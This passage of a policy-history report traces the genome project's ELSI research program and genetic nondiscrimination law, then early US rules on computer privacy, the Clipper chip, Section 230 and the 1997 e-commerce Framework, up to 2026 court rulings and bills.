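The Department of Energy spent another $18.2 million by the end of 1999 and later closed its program. By early 2000 the two agencies had supported more than 285 projects and conferences, which had produced about 625 articles, books, broadcasts, courses and other products. A few early grants produced little identifiable work. ERPEG could not always tell which ones, because neither agency had a system for tracking publications after a grant ended.

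The agencies also set up a joint working group under Nancy Wexler, a clinical psychologist. It began with seven members from fields such as genetics, law and ethics. In 1990 it chose four priorities: the use of new genetic tests in medicine, the privacy of genetic information, discrimination, and education. The group had little staff, so it worked through workshops, grant holders and task forces of outside experts.

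### Genetic discrimination from warning to law

The planners expected genetic tests to arrive long before treatments. A healthy person might then learn of a risk that no doctor could reduce, and an insurer or employer could use the same result to avoid future costs. American health insurers could often refuse applicants who seemed likely to become ill, or charge them more.

In January 1991 the NIH-DOE working group formed a task force on insurance, with members from insurers' organizations, patient groups and universities. In its report, *Genetic Information and Health Insurance* (1993), the task force considered the obvious remedy, a law giving special protection to genetic information, unlikely to succeed. Nobody could draw a clear line between genetic and other medical information, because many diseases have both genetic and other causes and even a standard medical history contains a good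 deal of genetic information.

The task force instead recommended basic health coverage for everyone, at a price that did not depend on anyone's past, present or future health. This also dealt with the insurers' main objection to a narrower ban, which DeWeese explains in *The ELSI Research Program and Genetic Nondiscrimination Legislation*. If people can keep a bad test result secret, those who expect to become ill will buy more insurance. Claims and premiums then rise, healthier customers leave, and premiums rise again. Covering everyone prevents this because healthy people cannot leave.

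Wexler soon briefed Hillary Clinton on the report at an awards dinner. Clinton chaired the White House task force on health reform, and the administration put the report's recommendations into its 1993 health bill, which failed in Congress.

The working group then took the narrower approach that its own task force had advised against. In July 1995 it held a workshop with the National Action Plan on Breast Cancer, a partnership of public and private bodies. The participants recommended that insurers not ask people for genetic information, use it to refuse coverage or set premiums, or disclose it without written consent. A second workshop, in October 1996, recommended similar limits for employers.

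The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 partly banned genetic discrimination in health insurance. Group health plans, which most employers used, could no longer treat a genetic risk as an existing illness or charge one member more than others because of it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 (GINA)* (2015), insurers could still use genetic information to price individual policies or raise an entire group's premium, and they could ask people to take genetic tests.

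In April 1991 the working group asked the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the Americans with Disabilities Act in the workplace, to treat genetic discrimination as disability discrimination. The commission's final regulations included none of the group's recommendations. The commission changed its position in March 1995, after about three years of negotiation with officials, grant holders and Senate staff. Workers could not rely on the new interpretation because no court ever confirmed it and the Supreme Court later narrowed the definition of disability.

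Members of Congress repeatedly introduced bills to close these gaps. By 2001 about 225 of the 435 members of the House had sponsored a bill by Louise Slaughter, a New York Democrat. But the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act did not become law until May 2008, 15 years after the task force's report. A shortage of research does not explain the last seven years of delay, since a majority of the House already supported a bill.

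### The Virginia Tech study

In a Virginia Tech thesis, DeWeese tested whether the program's recommendations had reached the legislation. DeWeese compared six bills introduced in 1999 and 2000, none of which passed, with the recommendations from the two workshops. DeWeese left out the 1993 report because it was mainly about reforming the whole health system.

DeWeese reduced the recommendations to five provisions: bans on denying coverage, adjusting premiums, disclosing results without consent and demanding genetic information, plus a penalty for breaking the rules. A computer program summarized each bill, and DeWeese checked which provisions the bill contained. Three bills had all five, two had four, and one had only two.

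This match is weak evidence of influence, because any bill against genetic discrimination by insurers would probably forbid them to refuse coverage or raise prices. DeWeese also took the categories for the four bans from a 1996 study of what existing laws typically prohibited, so a drafter could have found much the same list without reading the recommendations. DeWeese acknowledges that the match alone does not show influence, and sent a survey to the people involved.

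Nineteen of the 39 eligible people replied. Eleven had worked on the bills or attended the workshops, and seven of them said the bills included the recommendations. Several of these people were judging the influence of their own work. But Slaughter, who had no such stake, reported exchanging the recommendations in person and said the legislation had adopted them in full. Slaughter was the House sponsor of the 2008 Act, so the program probably influenced its wording.

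Congress might have acted even without the program. Representative David Obey and others had raised the danger of discrimination early in the genome project. Hanna (1995), in *Society's Choices*, points out that insurers' associations, OTA and the Institute of Medicine were also studying the problem, though the program paid for the institute's study. The program's most distinctive contribution may have been to keep a group of informed people working on the issue through years of failed bills.

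### What the Act leaves out, and how much discrimination there was

The 2008 Act forbids health insurers and employers to discriminate on the basis of genetic information. Such information includes the test results of a person and their relatives, and illnesses in the family. The Act does not cover life, disability or long-term care insurance, or employers with fewer than 15 workers. It also stops protecting people once the disease appears, so a woman with a gene that raises her risk of breast cancer must rely on other laws after a diagnosis.

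The gap for life and disability insurance follows a distinction the task force made in 1993, when it warned against applying its proposals uncritically to those policies. People choose whether to buy life insurance and how much, so insurers have more reason to worry about secret test results there. For health insurance, the Affordable Care Act of 2010 largely stopped insurers from refusing people or charging them more because of their health. This came much closer to what the task force had wanted, although Congress acted for reasons that had little to do with genetics.

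Researchers never established how common genetic discrimination was. The best-known early study, which Paul Billings and colleagues published in 1992 with money from the program, described 41 possible incidents. One man lost a job offer after revealing that he carried a gene for Gaucher's disease, which would not have affected his work. In a 1996 survey, 455 of 917 people who were at risk of a genetic condition, or whose children had one, reported discrimination of some kind. One woman said her employer had fired her after learning she was at risk of Huntington's disease, although it had promoted her three times in the previous 18 months.

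Another 1996 survey covered 332 members of genetic support groups. About 22% believed an insurer had refused health coverage to them or an affected relative, and 13% believed they or an affected relative had lost or been denied a job. These surveys recorded beliefs, and the respondents came from families that already had reason to worry. Some of the relatives were already ill, and insurers at the time often refused sick people whatever the cause of their illness. The surveys therefore show that some people had faced discrimination, or thought they had, but they do not measure how often healthy people faced it because of their genes.

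ERPEG listed this as one of the program's weaker areas, and the Congressional Research Service found few legal cases from before the Act. Fear of discrimination was better documented. In the support-group survey, about 9% of people had refused a genetic test because of it, and 18% had hidden genetic information from insurers. A law that made people willing to take useful tests could be worth having for that reason alone. But in a 2010 survey, 71% of Americans were still concerned about who could see their genetic information, so the Act does not seem to have reassured them much.

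### The dispute of 1996

Francis Collins, who succeeded Watson at NIH's genome center in 1993, wanted the working group to produce policy faster. He funded two professional staff positions and brought in more clinicians, laypeople and genome scientists. Juengst thought this was a mistake because he expected critics to judge the group as a government commission, and it lacked the authority and independence of one.

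The arrangement broke down early in 1996, when Collins vetoed the group's plan for an anthology on behavioral genetics, the study of how genes affect behavior. Lori Andrews, the law professor who had replaced Wexler as chair, resigned in February. She accused the center of interfering with the group's budget and public statements. She also accused Collins of beginning to "stack" the group's membership by adding a genome scientist as a voting member without its approval. Collins denied stopping the group from expressing opinions, but said there had to be "some limits to its autonomy because it is not a free-standing commission".

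Andrews's temporary replacement, the sociologist Troy Duster, wanted the group to be independent of the center. He also called it absurd to spend 95% of the money on mapping genes and 5% on studying the consequences, and asked, "What about 50:50?"

Collins and an official at the Department of Energy appointed outside reviewers in April. That December, the ELSI Evaluation Committee's *Report on the Joint NIH/DOE Committee* concluded that the working group had too broad a task for any single body, too few resources and too little independence. The reviewers also thought that an agency that maps genes was not the natural place to write rules for health insurance or medical records. They recommended dividing the work. The working group's remaining members resigned, and the group had ended by 1997.

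A panel inside the two agencies took over the review of grants. NIH created a committee to coordinate work on ethical questions across its institutes. In 1998 the secretary of health and human services set up an advisory committee on genetic testing, which later became the Secretary's Advisory Committee on Genetics, Health and Society.

Dolan and colleagues offer two interpretations of these events. Collins may have used the review to get rid of a group whose agenda differed from NIH's, or the review may have moved policy work to bodies better placed to do it. Both could be true. The country lost a panel that could choose its own subjects, set up task forces and draw directly on researchers the program funded. The secretary's committees, however, had a specific official to advise. They held public forums on genetic discrimination in 2000 and 2004 and told the secretary that many people were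 avoiding tests out of fear. But the second committee lasted only until 2011, and the grant program still has no comparable way to reach decision-makers.

### The "un-commission" and its critics

Some observers saw the program as an "unavoidable political tax" that Watson accepted to get the genome project approved. Andrews reported hearing Watson say at a meeting, "I wanted a group that would talk and talk and never get anything done." Watson had reportedly also wanted Shirley Temple Black, a former child film star turned diplomat, to lead it.

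The story comes from someone who had resigned in protest, and Watson may have been joking. His conduct suggests otherwise, since he made sure the working group included Jonathan Beckwith, a biologist who doubted the value of the genome project, and urged the group to be more active. Even if Watson meant to buy off opposition, the grant holders did not have to go along.

Critics doubted that ELSI researchers were independent of the genome project that funded them. To protect its own independence, the Council for Responsible Genetics, a group with roots in the recombinant DNA debate, refused to apply for the money. Juengst replied that outside reviewers, not genome officials, judged the proposals, and that researchers chose their own subjects. Several grant holders went on to criticize the project itself, including Dorothy Nelkin, who analyzed the metaphors that genome scientists used to promote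 their work. One geneticist called the project the only federal science program that "feeds the dogs that bite it". However, NIH once canceled a grant that reviewers had approved for a conference on violence, then reinstated it after a national controversy.

The program took for granted that the genome project was worth doing, a limit Juengst accepted. Experts who met in 1991 to rank research priorities did not rate the question of whether the project should go ahead. Two of the program's grant holders, George Annas and Sherman Elias, thought this was right, because nobody should rely on a project to judge its own worth. The limit may have outlasted the project. Dolan and colleagues suspect that NIH's genome institute gives less priority to studies that cannot help bring genetics into medical practice, which may include the most critical ones.

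Hanna, by contrast, thought the program supported scholarship well but had no authority over policy and no clear way to reach the people who did. Its results appeared in academic journals that few policymakers read. A House committee had made a similar criticism in 1992 and recommended a separate advisory commission. The first group of major grants, worth nearly $900,000, went to eight white men who were already specialists.

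Juengst answered that the program should be an "un-commission". A commission is a fixed panel that works through a list of questions, reports and dissolves. Juengst wanted a lasting community of researchers, any of whom could spot a problem and take it to whichever body could deal with it, such as a medical society, a journal or a federal agency. He also noted that national commissions had often failed. Hanna herself gives the example of the Biomedical Ethics Advisory Committee, which Congress created in 1985. The members of Congress who oversaw it deadlocked over abortion, and it closed without issuing a report.

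Neither writer was neutral, because Juengst had run the program and Hanna was writing for a panel considering how the country should make decisions about bioethics. The fairest way to compare their arguments is to look at what happened on particular issues.

### Consent, screening and gene patents

Juengst's best example concerns research on families. Scientists often study many relatives to find a disease gene, and federal rules on human subjects did not address some of the resulting problems. For example, the rules did not cover whether a scientist may ask one relative to recruit another, or whether a journal may publish a disguised family tree without asking the family's permission.

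Patients and scientists raised such questions at a conference that the program paid for in February 1991. The working group had not listed these questions as a priority. At a second meeting, in June 1992, research teams discovered that they were applying the same rules in contradictory ways. The program then brought geneticists and ethicists together with the NIH office that interprets the rules on human subjects. Within about a year, that office added a chapter on family studies to the guidebook it sends to every research review board in the country.

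An alliance of genetic support groups turned the advice into a brochure for its roughly 200 member organizations, and biomedical journal editors condemned the practice of disguising family trees. Officials at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention realized that they had been preparing blood samples from a national health survey for genetic studies without asking the donors, and held workshops on the problem. Hanna also counts the work on family studies as a success. That work had a client that wanted an answer and could send it to the boards that approve research.

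The program's studies of cystic fibrosis, a serious inherited lung disease, had a slower effect. Once scientists had found the gene, doctors could soon offer healthy people a test to see whether they might pass on the disease. In 1991 the program paid for pilot studies of how to offer the test without causing confusion or distress. Hanna expected them to add little to the policy debate, because the test was already spreading and OTA had finished its own report in 1992. But in 1997 an NIH panel used the results in its recommendations on testing, and medical societies began writing guidelines for the whole population. Doctors were already offering the test by then, so the results could affect only how they did it.

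Gene patents were the clearest failure of early warning. In 1988, OTA and the National Research Council both forecast trouble over commercialization, and the program's 1990 call for grant proposals listed it as a topic. The working group nevertheless left patents off its list of priorities because, according to one member, it assumed that other staff at the genome center were dealing with them. NIH's attempt to patent fragments of genes then led to a dispute between Watson and the director of NIH that contributed to Watson's resignation in 1992. Congress asked OTA to study the subject, and when it fixed the 5% share the next year, it specifically included legal issues about patents.

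The program had some influence on patents much later. Its researchers' findings informed a report by the secretary's advisory committee. That report became part of the evidence in a case against Myriad Genetics, which held patents on two genes linked to breast cancer. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that nobody can patent naturally occurring DNA merely by isolating it. Dolan and colleagues count this among the program's achievements, but the research was one contribution among several, and many other people opposed the patents.

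### Copying the model for nanotechnology

Other governments adopted similar set-asides. In 2001 the Netherlands reserved 4% of a €189 million genomics program for research on its social aspects, and Norway has spent 2% to 5% of the budgets of some biotechnology and nanotechnology programs on such research.

The best-known American copy of the ELSI program concerns nanotechnology, the engineering of materials and devices at the scale of billionths of a meter. The 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of December 2003 made research on ethical, legal, environmental and other social concerns part of the federal nanotechnology program. It did not reserve a percentage of the budget for such research, as the 1993 law on genome research had. It also called for public discussion, such as citizens' panels. From 2005 the National Science Foundation funded two centers on nanotechnology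 and society, at Arizona State University and the University of California, Santa Barbara.

In 2008 a presidential advisory panel concluded that nanotechnology raised no ethical concerns unique to it. Skeptics had said the same about genetics, and Juengst had partly agreed, arguing that genetic tests needed special attention mainly because people had long misused ideas about heredity. Nanotechnology had no such history, which may be one reason social research on it attracted less political interest.

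At the end of 2008 a National Research Council committee found that the government's plan for studying the health and environmental risks of nanotechnology lacked essential elements of a research strategy. The committee was criticizing safety research, where regulators most needed answers, rather than the two social science centers. The centers trained researchers and ran public discussions, including a citizens' forum at six sites in 2008. Congress has not passed a law on nanotechnology comparable to the one on genetic discrimination. Nanotechnology had no equivalent of the people who feared losing their health insurance, or of the member of Congress who reintroduced a bill for a decade on their behalf.

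## Early rules for computer networks and the internet

The researchers who studied the consequences of genetics and nanotechnology had funding but could not make anyone act on their findings. The people who set the first American rules for computer networks could compel action through statutes, export licenses and presidential directives, but they had to choose the rules before most people had ever used a network.

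Officials first had to decide whether the rules for older media suited computers. In 1966 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephones and broadcasting, opened an inquiry into computer services that ran over telephone lines. In 1971 it decided not to regulate data processing the way it regulated telephone companies. Between 1973 and 1997, officials and lawmakers made four more choices, about personal records, encryption, online speech and online commerce.

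### Personal records and the 1973 code

In the early 1970s, government departments, credit bureaus and insurers were moving their paper files onto computers. Elliot Richardson, the secretary of health, education, and welfare, set up an advisory committee to work out what harm this might do. Its 25 members included state legislators, welfare administrators, a union official, managers of large data systems and the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum. Most of them did not think the problem urgent at first, but they changed their minds over the next year, after hearing more than 100 witnesses.

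In 1973, Richardson's department, HEW, published the committee's findings as *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*. The committee concluded that computers were making it easier for organizations to affect people through their records, and harder for people to affect what organizations recorded. It also warned that the Social Security number was becoming a universal identifier, which someone could use to assemble a dossier on a person from scattered files. It admitted that assembling one was technically harder than most laypeople realized.

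They proposed five principles of fair information practice:

1. Nobody may keep a system of personal records whose existence is secret.
2. People must be able to find out what a record contains about them and how the organization uses it.
3. People must be able to stop information they gave for one purpose from serving another without their consent.
4. People must be able to correct their records.
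5. Organizations that hold personal records must make sure the data are reliable enough for their intended use, and must take precautions against misuse.

The committee wanted Congress to write these principles into a code covering every automated system of personal data, including those of private companies. Violators would face civil and criminal penalties. Individuals could sue, alone or as a group, for damages, including punitive damages, and courts could order an organization to stop violating the code.

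Congress passed the Privacy Act in December 1974, four months after the Watergate scandal forced President Nixon to resign. The act put most of the principles into law, but only for federal agencies. According to Creative Computing (1976), a magazine for computer hobbyists, agencies could collect only data that were "relevant and necessary" to their lawful work. Without express authority, they could not record how people used their rights of speech, press, association and religion. An early Senate bill would also have covered companies and state governments. Congress dropped both and created a commission to study them. In 1977 the commission recommended separate rules for each industry instead of one general code.

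The committee clearly influenced the wording of the act, but Watergate probably did more to get it passed. Watergate also helps explain why the act was so narrow, since the scandal had made people afraid of the government rather than of companies.

Several countries seem to have reached similar ideas about data protection at about the same time. The German state of Hesse passed a data protection law in 1970 and Sweden passed one in 1973, and the American committee had read reports from Sweden, Britain and Canada. The Americans produced the most quotable version, but the IT Law Wiki goes too far in crediting their 1973 principles with forming the basis of all later codes and laws on the collection of information. In 1980 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of rich countries, adopted similar guidelines. European countries wrote them into laws that applied to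 companies as well as governments, and in 1995 the European Union barred transfers of personal data to countries without adequate protection.

American companies faced only a few narrow laws, covering credit reports from 1970, video rental records from 1988 and websites for children from 1998. Otherwise they could mostly do what they liked with the data they held.

The warning about Social Security numbers was accurate, but Congress acted on only part of it. The 1974 act limited governments' power to demand the number, but two years later Congress allowed states to use it for taxes, welfare and driver's licenses. Nothing stopped businesses from using it as an identifier, and most large ones did. In 2017 hackers stole the personal data of about 147 million Americans from the credit bureau Equifax, including most of their Social Security numbers.

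The act has also been weak against the agencies it covers. The Social Security Administration gave a pilot's medical records to transportation officials, revealing that the pilot had HIV. In 2012 the Supreme Court ruled that people could recover only financial losses under the act, so the pilot could not claim for distress. In 2025 employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body set up by President Trump, gained access to records at several agencies. By October 2026 a court had ruled that one agency's disclosures to DOGE were unlawful.

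A bill introduced on December 3, 2026 would let courts order agencies to stop sharing data, according to *Representative April McClain Delaney Introduces Bill to Strengthen Privacy Protections* (2026), published by her office. Existing law lacks this remedy, which the 1973 committee had proposed. McClain Delaney is a Democrat and a critic of the administration, and her description of DOGE's conduct reflects that.

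### The Clipper chip

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s strong encryption was becoming cheap enough for ordinary products, and law enforcement officials expected it to make wiretaps useless. Their concern became urgent in 1992, when AT&T planned to sell a device that would encrypt telephone calls.

On April 16, 1993 the White House announced an alternative. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had designed a chip called Clipper that would encrypt calls while leaving the government a way in. It worked as follows:

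1. Two telephones agreed on a fresh key for each call, and their chips used it to scramble the speech with a secret method called Skipjack.
2. Each chip also transmitted a short block of data containing its serial number and the key for that call, which it had locked with a second key unique to the chip.
3. The government kept a copy of every chip's unique key, split into two halves. One federal agency held each half.
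4. Investigators with legal authority for a wiretap could collect both halves, unlock the key for the call and listen.

Using Clipper was voluntary, but the administration hoped to make it the standard by buying it in bulk, and AT&T agreed to put it in its telephones. Export controls, which treated strong encryption as a weapon, gave the government more leverage. Companies could freely export only products with short keys, typically 40 bits long, which were easy to break. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French student found the right one in eight days using the idle time of computers at research institutes. The administration offered to let companies export products with Clipper, which had an 80-bit key.

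Civil liberties groups and computer companies, often on opposite sides, both opposed the plan. They argued that criminals would choose another product, so the plan could work only if the government later made it compulsory. They also argued that foreign customers would not buy telephones whose keys were held by the US government, that outside experts could not check a secret method for flaws, and that a store of everyone's keys would attract spies and thieves. In a 1994 Time/CNN poll, 80% of Americans opposed the chip.

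That year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way to cheat it. A receiving chip would unscramble a call only if the accompanying block of data passed a 16-bit check, so a random block had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. Blaze calculated that a computer would need about 42 minutes on average to find a fake that passed. Someone who sent the fake would get the NSA's strong encryption while giving investigators nothing useful. Forty-two minutes was too long to wait before most telephone calls, but the discovery badly damaged the argument that people should trust a design they could not inspect.

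Few people outside the government bought the telephones. In a July 1994 letter to Representative Maria Cantwell, who wanted to relax the export controls, Vice President Gore backed away from using Clipper for computer networks. The administration then tried milder versions in which private companies would hold the keys. From the end of 1996 it let companies export somewhat stronger encryption if they promised to develop such "key recovery" systems, but few customers wanted these systems. In January 2000 the government allowed companies to export most retail encryption products with keys of any length, after a single review.

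The export controls had been hard to sustain because foreign companies could sell strong encryption themselves and anyone could copy software across a border. Vermeer (2024) compares four technologies in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, published by RAND, and observes that governments find nonphysical assets far harder to control than physical ones. The controls also led programmers to build weak encryption for export into widely used software, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick modern browsers into using it.

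The FBI succeeded with a different plan in October 1994, when Congress passed a law requiring telephone companies to make their networks easy to wiretap. The law was compulsory and applied to a small number of companies that already needed government permission to operate, whereas Clipper depended on the choices of millions of customers. Thirty years later, hackers linked to the Chinese government broke into several American telephone companies and reached the systems that handle court-ordered wiretaps. The breach is good evidence for the objection that a way in for investigators is also a target for spies, but it doesn't prove that thieves would have reached Clipper's keys, which the government planned to guard separately.

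The officials' forecast was partly right. Strong encryption spread, and by 2016 WhatsApp was using it to protect a billion people's messages. How much this has harmed police work is less clear. The FBI said it could not open nearly 7,800 phones in the year to September 2017, but admitted in 2018 that it had greatly overcounted.

### The Communications Decency Act and Section 230

In 1995 members of Congress foresaw two different problems with online speech. James Exon, a Democratic senator from Nebraska, worried that children would find pornography. His proposal made it a crime to send "indecent" material to minors over a computer network, or to display "patently offensive" material where minors could see it. Offenders could go to prison for up to two years.

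Representatives Chris Cox, a California Republican, and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, were more worried about the courts. In 1991 a federal judge had ruled that CompuServe, an early online service, was not liable for a defamatory newsletter because, like a bookshop, it had not reviewed the contents. In 1995 a New York judge reached the opposite result in a suit against Prodigy, a competitor, by Stratton Oakmont, a brokerage that a user had accused of fraud. Prodigy deleted offensive posts to keep its service suitable for families, and the judge decided that this made it a publisher, responsible for everything its users wrote. After these rulings, the safest policy for an online service was not to review what its users posted.

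The House passed Cox and Wyden's amendment by 420 votes to 4 in August 1995. Congress combined it with Exon's proposal in the Communications Decency Act, part of a large telecommunications law that President Clinton signed in February 1996. The amendment became Section 230. Under it, an online service is not legally the publisher or speaker of what someone else posts, and it is not liable for removing, in good faith, material it considers objectionable. These protections do not cover federal crimes or copyright, and in 2018 Congress added an exception for sex trafficking.

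In June 1997 the Supreme Court struck down the ban on indecent and patently offensive material. The justices found the wording vague and thought it would suppress speech that adults had a right to. They expected that parents would soon be able to use filtering software, which would restrict less speech. They also declined to treat the internet like radio and television, where the government had long had more power over content. They left Section 230 in force, so companies kept their protection from lawsuits without the criminal ban that Congress had meant to accompany it.

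Later in 1997 a federal appeals court interpreted Section 230 very broadly. An unknown person had posted advertisements on America Online for T-shirts that joked about the Oklahoma City bombing, and listed Kenneth Zeran's telephone number. Zeran received many angry calls and asked the company to remove the posts, but new ones kept appearing. The court ruled that Section 230 protected the company even after he complained. A bookshop or newsstand in the same position could have been liable once it knew about the material.

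Cox and Wyden expected companies to moderate more once moderation no longer exposed them to lawsuits, and they expected new services to grow. Both happened. Every large platform now removes a great deal of material, and sites built on users' reviews, videos and encyclopedia entries would have been hard to run if each contribution could bring a lawsuit.

Cox and Wyden, who wrote Section 230, did not foresee companies with billions of users that earn their money from advertising and use software to choose what each person sees. In 2023 they told the Supreme Court that the law protects such recommendations too, because online services were already recommending material in 1996. They were defending their own law 27 years later, but their account of what they meant may well be accurate. Even so, Congress in 1995 was thinking about message boards, where the company's main decision was whether to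 delete a post, and it had no reason to discuss what happens when software promotes a post to millions of strangers.

### Restraint as policy: the 1997 Framework

On July 1, 1997, five days after the Supreme Court's ruling, the White House published *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*. Ira Magaziner, an adviser to President Clinton, led the 18 federal agencies that produced it. A newsletter from the law firm Wiley, Rein & Fielding, *Administration Calls For No New Tax Or Regulation Of Internet* (1997), reports that Magaziner called it a commitment by government not to act.

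The Framework foresaw risks mainly from governments, which it feared would tax online sales, license online businesses and restrict content before the market had a chance to develop. It said that attempts to regulate were "likely to be outmoded by the time they are finally enacted", and that sixty years of rules for telephones, radio and television should not be assumed to fit the internet. It recommended that private companies lead and that governments intervene only where necessary, with simple and predictable rules.

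The White House's *Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents* (1997) records the president's directive that the heads of departments and agencies follow the Framework's principles in any future action on electronic commerce. In 1998, Congress temporarily banned new taxes on internet access, and members of the World Trade Organization agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions. Congress later made its ban permanent.

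"A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce" called for the tariff ban to be put in place quickly, "before vested interests form to protect those tariffs". This was much like Collingridge's reasoning, but the Framework did not apply it to personal data. Companies were beginning to build businesses on collecting that data, and they too would become an interest group that wanted to keep things as they were.

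On privacy, the administration relied on companies to regulate themselves. It expected them to tell customers what they collected, give them a choice about how it was used and settle disputes, perhaps with the help of new technology. If this did not work, the administration wrote, "we will reevaluate this policy". It did not say when it would do so, what would count as failure or which official would be responsible. The National Institutes of Health had also planned from the start to revise its recombinant DNA rules, but it had a committee that met regularly and a director who could change them.

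The administration was firmer about children, warning that government might have to act if industry did not. In 1998 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, reported that most sites aimed at children were collecting personal information from them, and asked for a law. Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act that October.

### The FTC's request for a privacy law

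For everyone else, the FTC surveyed websites to see whether self-regulation was working. In 1998 it found that 92% of commercial sites in a random sample collected personal information and that only 14% disclosed anything about what they did with it. The next year Mary Culnan, a professor at Georgetown University, found much more disclosure, but only 10% of busy sites had statements that touched on all four of the principles the FTC considered essential. A majority of the commissioners recommended giving industry more time.

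The four principles, which descended from the 1973 code, were notice of what a site collects, choice about further uses, access to one's own data, and security. In early 2000 the FTC examined a random sample of 335 busy sites and, separately, 91 of the 100 most popular sites. It published the results in *Privacy Online* (2000).

| Practice | Random sample | Most popular sites |
|---|---|---|
| Collected an email address or other identifying information | 97% | 99% |
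| Posted at least one statement about privacy | 88% | 100% |
| Met the basic standards for notice and choice | 41% | 60% |
| Followed all four principles at least in part | 20% | 42% |
| Displayed a seal from a privacy program | 8% | 45% |

In May 2000 the commissioners voted 3 to 2 to ask Congress for a law that would make all four principles compulsory for commercial websites. The majority wanted general wording that did not depend on any particular technology, and an agency to fill in the details.

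Orson Swindle, one of the two commissioners who did not fully agree, called the survey report "embarrassingly flawed". In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle*, he objected that the majority was abandoning self-regulation without good reason. Ronald Plesser, a lawyer for online companies, told Nextgov that the FTC had not examined what was happening in the market (*FTC, senator seek online privacy rules*, 2000). He had been general counsel to the commission that studied private companies' use of records in the 1970s.

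The critics had some reason to want more time. Privacy statements had become far more common in two years, although the samples were not drawn in quite the same way. The survey also measured only what sites promised, and a site could protect data without saying so or break its promises. Even so, self-regulation was weakly enforced. Seal programs were the main way of enforcing it, and fewer than one site in ten in the random sample belonged to one.

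The FTC could not require companies to follow the principles. Usually it could punish only those that broke their own promises, so a company that promised nothing was fairly safe. Congress did not pass the law. In 2001 a new FTC chairman said the agency would concentrate on enforcing existing laws, and after the September 11 attacks Congress was more interested in collecting information than in limiting its collection.

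### Did restraint fail?

The Framework made two forecasts, and one of them was good. It said online commerce could reach tens of billions of dollars by 2000 if governments left it alone. According to the FTC, estimates of online retail sales for 1999 ranged from $20 billion to $33 billion. Online advertising grew from $267 million in 1996 to $4.6 billion in 1999, and by 2022 Americans were spending more than $1 trillion a year in online shops. In a later progress report, the Clinton administration called its principles "durable", which was a fair description as far as growth was concerned.

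It is harder to show that restraint caused the growth. The United States also had a large single market, plenty of investors, strong universities and a network that the government had paid to develop. European countries had general privacy laws throughout this period, and people there took to online shopping too, which has long had a larger share of retail sales in Britain than in the United States. Privacy laws therefore do not seem to prevent online commerce, although Europe's stricter rules may be one reason why most of the largest platforms are American. The argument that restraint caused growth is stronger for Section 230, because a site that publishes millions of strangers' posts could not check each one for defamation.

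Advocates of regulation also made a poor forecast. To persuade Congress, the FTC argued that people would not shop on sites they did not trust, and cited one estimate that privacy fears could cost up to $18 billion in online sales by 2002, against projected sales of $40 billion. Congress did not act, but people who told pollsters that they distrusted websites still bought from them, and sales in 2002 came to about $45 billion.

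The Framework's second forecast, that industry would protect privacy by itself, was wrong. The FTC had good evidence of this by May 2000, when Google was less than two years old and Facebook did not exist. Acting then would have been much easier than it is now. So the main failure came after the forecast. The administration had promised to reconsider its policy, and the FTC had measured the results and reported that the policy was not working, but no one had a duty to respond.

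Critics say this delay locked in the harm. Companies invested heavily in collecting data while there was no rule against it, which raised what Collingridge called the control cost. Doing nothing in 1997 therefore left governments less free to regulate later than it had seemed. Advertisers came to depend on detailed profiles, and the companies that sold the advertising became some of the richest in the world. Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, told Congress in June 2026 that the similar privacy laws in several states reflected the influence of Big Tech more than agreement on how to protect consumers. Fitzgerald (2026) is a committed campaigner, but lobbying by established firms would be expected from Collingridge's argument.

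The law the FTC wanted might not have prevented much. Notice and choice depend on people reading privacy policies and refusing consent. Europe's 1995 rules gave people more rights, yet for two decades American platforms collected data on Europeans much as they did on Americans, partly because enforcement was weak. The 1973 code might have done more, because it would have required consent for each new use of data and let people sue in groups. It would probably also have made some free services less profitable, and perhaps kept some from starting.

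Section 230 should be judged separately. Cox and Wyden solved the problem they saw, and the worst complaints about the law concern designs that companies adopted at least a decade later. Setting a date for Congress to review the law might have helped, but a service that feared losing its protection in a few years would have found it harder to attract investors. Both sides in arguments about AI now cite these episodes, and Vermeer thinks the internet model would suit only AI that poses minimal risks.

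### Section 230 and federal privacy law in 2026

Section 230 is still in force, but judges have been narrowing it. In 2024 a federal appeals court allowed a suit against TikTok over the death of a ten-year-old girl who had copied a "blackout challenge" video. TikTok's software had recommended the video to her, and the judges treated the recommendation as the company's own speech. Plaintiffs in other cases have argued that an app's design is defective, a claim that does not depend on what users posted. By March 2026, Meta had lost social media addiction cases before juries.

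On August 10, 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that covers California, ruled that Section 230 is a defense against liability and not an immunity from being sued. Immunity would let a company appeal as soon as a judge refused to dismiss a case. Under this ruling, the company has to go through the whole case first. Masnick and Beadon write in *section 230*, a collection of posts on the technology blog Techdirt, that more than 3,000 suits against Meta, TikTok and other companies can now go forward.

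Masnick, who has defended the law for years, argues that its purpose was to get lawsuits dismissed early, because a website that has to pay for a full trial each time will delete anything that might cause trouble, even if it would have won in court. In 2008 a judge of the same court had warned of "death by ten thousand duck-bites", and Cox and Wyden have said the judge understood their law correctly.

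The two sides also disagree about the history. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen wrote that Congress had made only "minor modifications" to the House version, which would be an odd way to add immunity from suit. Jeff Kosseff, who wrote a history of Section 230, replies that the negotiators deliberately added a sentence saying that no one may bring a case under an inconsistent state law. Kosseff has the stronger argument, because that sentence would be largely redundant if Congress had meant only to limit liability. But even if the companies have a strong argument for immunity, the suits may still have merit, a question the Ninth Circuit did not decide.

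Congress has not repealed the law. In *Bad Internet Bills*, Fight for the Future is asking people to oppose efforts to make it expire. The House passed a children's online safety bill in June 2026, but Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) reports that a competing Senate measure stood in its way.

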